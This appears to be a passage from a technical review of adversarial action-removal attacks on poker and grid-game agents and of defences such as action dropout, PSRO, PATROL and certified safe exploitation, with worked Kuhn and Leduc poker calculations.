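The public mask caused about three-quarters as much damage as the private mask. The intervals for the two learned masks overlap, so seeing the card may have helped less than the averages suggest, or not at all. The public mask's interval lies just outside the random mask's, which supports Kujur's conclusion that an adversary doesn't need to see the card to do targeted damage.

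The public mask also interfered more often, affecting 79% of the victim's decisions compared with 66% for the private mask. One would expect this from an adversary that has to treat strong and weak hands alike.

Kuhn poker is small enough to calculate how much an adversary gains from seeing the victim's card. An adversary that can't see the card can distinguish only whether the victim is opening or facing a bet. Its most damaging mask removes the option to bet in the first situation and to call in the second, which costs the victim one chip per hand. If the adversary can see the card, the most damaging mask costs the victim 4/3 of a chip per hand. Hiding the card therefore prevents at most a quarter of the possible damage.

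In Leduc, a mask can make the victim lose nine chips per hand without using the victim's private card. Kujur's public adversary took less than a fifth of that. It also took less than the private adversary, probably more because of how well each one learned than because of the information each had.

### Action removal in games with nothing hidden

Both players see the whole position in Kujur's two grid games. In the chase, the victim tries to reach a goal before an opponent intercepts it. The victim can move in four directions or stay still. Results range from −1 to +1.

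| Mask | Victim's average result | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.70 ± 0.01 | |
| Random | +0.04 ± 0.18 | −0.66 |
| Always remove "up" | +0.71 ± 0.10 | +0.01 |
| Learned | −0.58 ± 0.03 | −1.27 |

The intervals for the learned and random masks are far apart. Always removing "up" had no measurable effect because the victim could take another route. The learned mask could remove a different move at each position, including the one the victim needed most.

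This comparison is less controlled than the one in Leduc, where Kujur matched the number of masked information sets. The random mask removed each of the five actions with a probability of 0.3, or 1.5 actions on average, while a learned mask normally removes one, so the number of actions removed doesn't explain why the random mask did less harm. But if the random mask changed on every move, the victim could often take a blocked step one turn later, which a fixed learned mask would never allow.

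The resource-collection game gives much weaker evidence. The players compete for four resources, and each player's score is the difference between their totals. The learned mask lowered the victim's score by 0.13 and the random mask by 0.10, and Kujur gives no intervals for either.

Always removing "up" raised the victim's score by 0.32. A perfect player can't benefit from losing an option, so this gain must come from how the agents learned or from chance. While an effect this large is unexplained, a difference of 0.03 between two masks is impossible to interpret.

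The chase game shows that action removal can work without hidden information. An adversary can do heavy damage wherever a few actions matter much more than the rest. In the chase, the opponent already knows where the victim is, so a missing move reveals nothing new about its position. With hidden cards, removing an action for one card can also hurt the victim when it holds another. In Kuhn poker, deleting the King's opening bet exposes the Jack, because the opponent can now recognise every bet as a bluff. If the victim doesn't adjust, it loses an extra 1/6 of a chip per hand, and two-thirds of that comes from continuing to bluff with the Jack.

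## Defences and what they achieved

Most published defences are designed against opponents that play within the rules. The tests of defences against action removal in poker come from Kujur, who tried two in Leduc and found that neither helped much.

### Training with missing actions

Both defences remove legal actions at random during training so that the agent learns to play without them. *Action dropout* removes individual actions, while a *random mask ensemble* trains the agent on a set of random masks, each of which removes the same actions over many hands.

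| Training | Victim's average winnings under attack |
|---|---|
| Standard | −2.45 ± 0.60 |
| Action dropout | −1.82 ± 0.31 |
| Random mask ensemble | −2.64 ± 0.54 |

Action dropout cut the average loss by 0.63 chips per hand, about a quarter. The margin of error on that difference is roughly 0.68 chips, so the improvement could be due to chance. The mask ensemble did slightly worse than standard training, but the difference was much smaller than the margin of error.

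Even a real improvement might not mean that the victim plays better, because its opponent shares its training and may have become worse at exploiting missing actions. Kujur did not test the defended agents against a fixed strong opponent. The adversary normally learns its mask while playing against the agent it attacks, so it presumably had a chance to adapt to both defences.

Random removal also prepares an agent poorly for a deliberate attack. Suppose that in each hand of Kuhn poker, chance removes either the King's opening bet or its call, with equal probability, but never both. The agent can bet the King whenever the bet is available and otherwise check and call. It then opens with a bet on half its Kings, as in the equilibrium at *a* = 1/6, and the removal does not reduce its expected winnings. If an adversary removes both actions, an agent that otherwise keeps to this strategy loses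 8/9 of a chip per hand to a best response. An agent that adjusts perfectly still loses 2/3 of a chip per hand.

### Protecting the most important decisions

Kujur concludes that a defender should instead protect the information sets where reach probability and value gap are both high. The defender could prevent the adversary from affecting the agent's actions there or give the agent a second way to carry them out. The proposal is untested and assumes that the defender can secure part of the platform while the adversary controls the rest.

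Kuhn poker is small enough to try this defence by hand. The table shows the most the victim can lose to an adversary with no budget limit when the defender protects one information set.

| Protected information set | Reach × value gap | Worst loss per hand |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 4/3 |
| King, facing a bet | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Jack, facing a bet | 1/6 | 4/3 |
| Queen, opening | 1/18 | 7/6 |

Protecting the King's call halves the worst loss. The Jack's fold has the same score, but protecting it doesn't help, because the adversary can instead force the Jack to open with a bet. The opponent then calls and wins the same two chips. Protecting the Queen's opening helps a little, even though its score is much lower.

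The score measures the loss from one deletion when nobody adjusts, but an adversary blocked at one decision will adjust. In a game this small, a defender can do better by calculating the worst masked game under each possible protection. That calculation is much harder in larger games, where the score might still be a useful first guess.

### Solving the masked game afresh

A defender who knows the mask can calculate an equilibrium of the masked game and play it. Kujur notes that counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) is not a direct defence unless someone reruns it on the masked game. The table compares two first players, each against a best response. One keeps to the ordinary equilibrium at *a* = 0 wherever the mask allows, and the other switches to the new equilibrium.

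| Deleted in Kuhn poker | Loss without adjusting | Loss after solving afresh |
|---|---|---|
| King's call | 8/9 | 1/18 |
| King's call and opening bet | 8/9 | 2/3 |
| The published full-budget mask | 7/6 | 7/6 |

Solving the game again from scratch removes the loss caused by the learner, but not the loss caused by the game itself. It recovers all of the loss when the victim has another good way to play its cards, and none when the victim has no choices left. Only restoring the removed actions can recover the remaining loss.

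The defender also needs to know the whole mask in advance. An agent that compares its available actions with the rules discovers a deletion only when it reaches that decision. To avoid needing the King's call, it has to know at the opening that the call will be missing. The adversary must also keep the mask fixed, since a new mask requires a new solution. No one has published a solution for any of the learned Leduc masks, so it is unknown how much of those losses a victim could recover.

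### Training against exploiters

NFSP's averaging and PPO's entropy bonus both make it harder for an opponent that follows the rules to exploit an agent. A more direct defence is to train an exploiter against the frozen agent, then retrain the agent to beat that exploiter.

Repeating this can produce the same kind of cycle as policy gradient learning. In Kuhn poker, the first player may switch between folding and calling with every Queen, while the exploiter switches between bluffing with every Jack and never bluffing. Each new version of the agent does better than the last against the latest exploiter, but loses 1/6 of a chip per hand to the next exploiter. *PATROL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a paper on defending agents in two-player games, demonstrates the same cycle in matching pennies.

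Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) avoid the cycle by keeping the earlier strategies:

1. The program calculates the average result for every pairing of the two players' stored strategies.
2. It treats these results as a small game and finds that game's equilibrium, which gives each player a mixture of stored strategies.
3. It trains a best response to each player's mixture and adds it to the other player's store.
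4. It repeats the process until the new best responses gain nothing.

In the Kuhn example, the first player's stored strategies are to call or fold every Queen, and the second player's are to bluff or check every Jack. Against a bluffer, the first player averages +1/6 by calling and −1/6 by folding. Against a player who never bluffs, the first player averages −1/6 by calling and 0 by folding. At the equilibrium of these four results, the first player calls with a Queen one time in three and the second bluffs with a Jack one time in three, as in the equilibrium of Kuhn poker.

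The method assumes that the attacker plays legally and that training can find good approximate best responses. If the trained exploiters do not find a weakness, the population contains no agent that exploits it.

*League training* also keeps a pool of opponents but usually chooses them by simpler rules. The "K-best" league that Murgoci and colleagues use rates its members by their match results and replaces the lowest-rated one when the current agent has a higher rating. This favours generally strong players. An exploiter that beats the current agent but loses to everyone else could get a low rating and drop out, even though the agent would learn most about its own weakness by playing against it. Some leagues therefore add exploiters trained only to beat the main agent.

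A defender can also keep several strategies and switch between them during play. *SUB-PLAY* (2024) proposes this for games where agents see only part of the situation. Attackers were somewhat less effective when they could train against only a third of the victim's strategies, so part of the protection depends on keeping the strategies secret.

In poker, switching between strategies can help even when the attacker knows all of them, because choosing one at random for each hand produces a mixed strategy. A first player who tosses a coin to decide whether to call or fold with a Queen loses at most 1/12 of a chip per hand, half the maximum loss from always calling or always folding. Choosing one strategy for a whole session offers less protection, because the opponent can identify it and respond.

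### What PATROL proves

Guo and colleagues assume that the attacker can train against a fixed agent but can't inspect its internals or change the game. Their method, PATROL, trains several strategies for each player, two in most experiments. In each round, it finds each strategy's strongest stored opponent and uses PPO to improve the strategy against that opponent. At the end, it keeps the strongest strategy for each player.

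The main theorem is that training converges to a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain more than ε by changing only its own strategy. Here ε is the error of the neural network that estimates the players' results, and it shrinks as the network receives more data. When ε is small, an attacker could do at most slightly better than the agent's training partner.

This doesn't guarantee that the agent wins. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, a game in which one simulated robot tries to get past another, PATROL's first player won only 24% of its games against PATROL's second player. Similarly, a perfect first player in Kuhn poker loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand.

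The theorem applies to games in which both players see the same situation and act simultaneously. Guo and colleagues state that the guarantee no longer holds for games in which players take turns, such as poker. They suggest replacing PPO with a method such as CFR, though the resulting defence would have no proof.

One step of the proof also looks doubtful. The proof establishes an inequality between successive strategies in training, then applies it to the current strategy and the equilibrium. Applying it there would normally require each player's payoff to be concave in its own strategy, but the theorem is supposed to hold without that condition.

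The experiments used matching pennies, six mathematical games, four contests between simulated robots, Pong and StarCraft II. Guo and colleagues froze each of their trained agents and trained new opponents against it with two attack methods. These opponents won less often than those trained against ordinary self-play agents, although the difference was unclear in a sumo contest between four-legged robots. On average, they also did no better than PATROL's own training partner. This is better evidence of robustness than a match between agents, but a stronger attack might still find a weakness that both methods missed.

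A defence in Go shows why defences need testing against new adversaries. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes nine rounds in which researchers trained adversaries and then retrained the program against them. They then trained new adversaries against the final version, and the defence did not withstand them. One of the new adversaries took about 1,400 GPU-days to train, compared with about 7,300 for the last adversary used in the defence. Unlike poker, Go has no hidden information, so the result doesn't carry over directly.

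### Safe exploitation

An opponent can also mislead an agent that adapts. *Safe exploitation* reduces this risk by limiting how far the agent may depart from equilibrium. In Kuhn poker, folding every Queen to an opponent who seems never to bluff gains about 0.056 chips per hand but risks about 0.111. If the risk is capped at 0.05 chips, the agent can lower its calling rate with a Queen from 33% to about 18% and gain 0.025 chips per hand.

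In this example, each chip gained requires risking two. The trade-off is better in Leduc, where *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* describes a cautious strategy that achieves 46% of a best response's gain with 6% of its exploitability.

The paper's method, confidence-scheduled restricted responses, works as follows in Leduc:

1. The agent starts with an equilibrium strategy and counts the opponent's actions. It groups similar situations together, which leaves 30 frequencies to monitor.
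2. At six points in an 800-hand match, it calculates a range of plausible values for each frequency. The ranges allow for repeated checking, so the chance of any false alarm in the whole match should be at most 5%.
3. It treats a frequency as a weakness only if the whole range lies more than ten percentage points from the equilibrium value. It then assumes the smallest deviation in the range. If an equilibrium player raises 10% of the time and the range is 25% to 45%, for example, the agent's model raises about 25% of the time.
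4. It computes a *restricted response*, a strategy that does well against an opponent who follows the model with weight *p* at each decision and otherwise plays as well as possible. At *p* = 0 this is an equilibrium strategy, and at *p* = 1 it is a best response to the model.
5. It calculates exactly how much a best response would win from the new strategy above the normal game value. This amount is the strategy's *certificate*, *B*.
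6. If *B* is within a fixed budget, 0.15 chips per hand in the main tests, the agent may play the strategy and try a higher *p*. If *B* is too large, the agent lowers *p*.

The guarantee follows from the definition of a best response. No opponent can win more than the best response does, so

expected winnings ≥ game value − *B* ≥ game value − 0.15

This limit holds even if the opponent knows the agent's strategy and has deceived it about everything else. An agent with a wrong model may miss an opportunity, but it cannot break the limit. Actual winnings still vary with the cards.

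The method was tested against 24 hand-written opponents, with ten seeds for each. The gains below are in chips per hand above the game value, measured over the last fifth of each match.

| Method | Average gain | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Best response once winnings confirm a weakness | 0.034 | not certified |
| Best response to the model in half of hands | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response with *p* fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
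| Scheduled restricted response | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Best response with full knowledge of the opponent | 1.169 | 6.11 |

The scheduled method achieved about 18% of the available gain. Fixing *p* at 0.5 did nearly as well and happened to stay within the budget, so most of the benefit comes from the restricted response, not the schedule. The schedule does, however, enforce the budget. On a smaller set of opponents, fixing *p* at 0.7 produced an exploitability of 0.248.

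The running agent also played against adaptive opponents. One recalculated a best response whenever the agent changed its strategy. Without a budget, the agent lost 1.79 chips per hand to this opponent; with the budget, its expected loss on the worst hand was 0.063 chips. Against an opponent that first made deliberate mistakes to bait the agent, the budget cut the loss from 1.25 chips per hand to 0.009. Across Leduc, a five-rank Leduc and liar's dice, all 36,000 hands stayed within the certified limits, allowing for a small calculation error. The limit follows mathematically from the best-response calculation, so this test mainly checks that the software works.

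A cautious agent can also miss nearly all of its possible winnings. In five-rank Leduc, three opponents each had a serious mistake that was rarely visible, and a best response won at least 1.3 chips per hand from each of them. The agent saw too few examples of these mistakes in 800 hands and gained nothing.

A budget per hand also lets losses accumulate. At 0.15 chips per hand, the guarantee allows an expected loss of 120 chips over 800 hands. *SafeAdapt-Poker* (2026) instead sets one budget for the whole session and tracks the agent's cumulative departures from a safe strategy.

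Exact certificates require a game small enough to compute an exact best response. This computation takes about three milliseconds in Leduc but is impractical in full-size no-limit hold'em. A trained exploiter or local best response can't replace it, because each gives a lower bound on exploitability and a certificate needs an upper bound. The researchers leave this problem to future work.

The guarantee also assumes that the agent's chosen actions are carried out. An equilibrium player in Kuhn poker has a certified exploitability of zero, but it can lose 8/9 of a chip per hand if an adversary prevents it from calling with a King.

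### AlphaExploitem

Murgoci and colleagues built AlphaExploitem, an adaptive agent without a certificate. It uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, to summarise each earlier hand against the current opponent and combine the summaries. A separate part of the network processes the current hand. The agent trained with PPO against a K-best league, its own past versions and a set of hand-written weak players.

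The researchers also tested the same trained agent with its record of past hands hidden, to find out how much those hands contributed. The table gives average winnings per hand. Opponents are "familiar" if they took part in training and "new" otherwise.

| Opponents | Equilibrium player | Agent, past hands hidden | Agent, past hands visible | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, familiar | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
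| Kuhn, new | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Leduc, familiar | 0.41 | 0.54 | 1.10 | 1.53 |
| Leduc, new | 0.53 | 0.52 | 1.16 | 1.92 |

Access to past hands at least doubled the agent's winnings in every group. In Leduc, the agent won 60% of the maximum possible amount from opponents it had never played, compared with 28% for the equilibrium player. Without this access, it did no better than the equilibrium player against new opponents, so the agent's advantage over the equilibrium player came from adapting to those opponents.

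None of these opponents tries to exploit the agent. All but one play the same way throughout, and the other switches between two styles every 50 hands, whatever the agent does.

AlphaExploitem came close to breaking even against an equilibrium player in Leduc. Murgoci and colleagues take this as evidence that learning to exploit others did not weaken its basic play. However, this result does not measure AlphaExploitem's exploitability, because an equilibrium opponent doesn't punish a player for mixing equally good actions in the wrong proportions.

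AlphaExploitem's strategy also depends on the play it has observed, so a match against an equilibrium player does not test the strategy a deceptive opponent could induce. *StratFormer* (2026), which describes another adaptive agent for Leduc, warns that a best response to a wrong model of the opponent can be highly exploitable.

In Leduc, researchers could measure this risk by stopping AlphaExploitem after a given series of hands, recording its action probabilities for the next hand and calculating an exact best response to them. Repeating this after different series, including deceptive ones, would show how exploitable the agent becomes as it adapts. Murgoci and colleagues calculated best responses to all their weak opponents but report none to AlphaExploitem.
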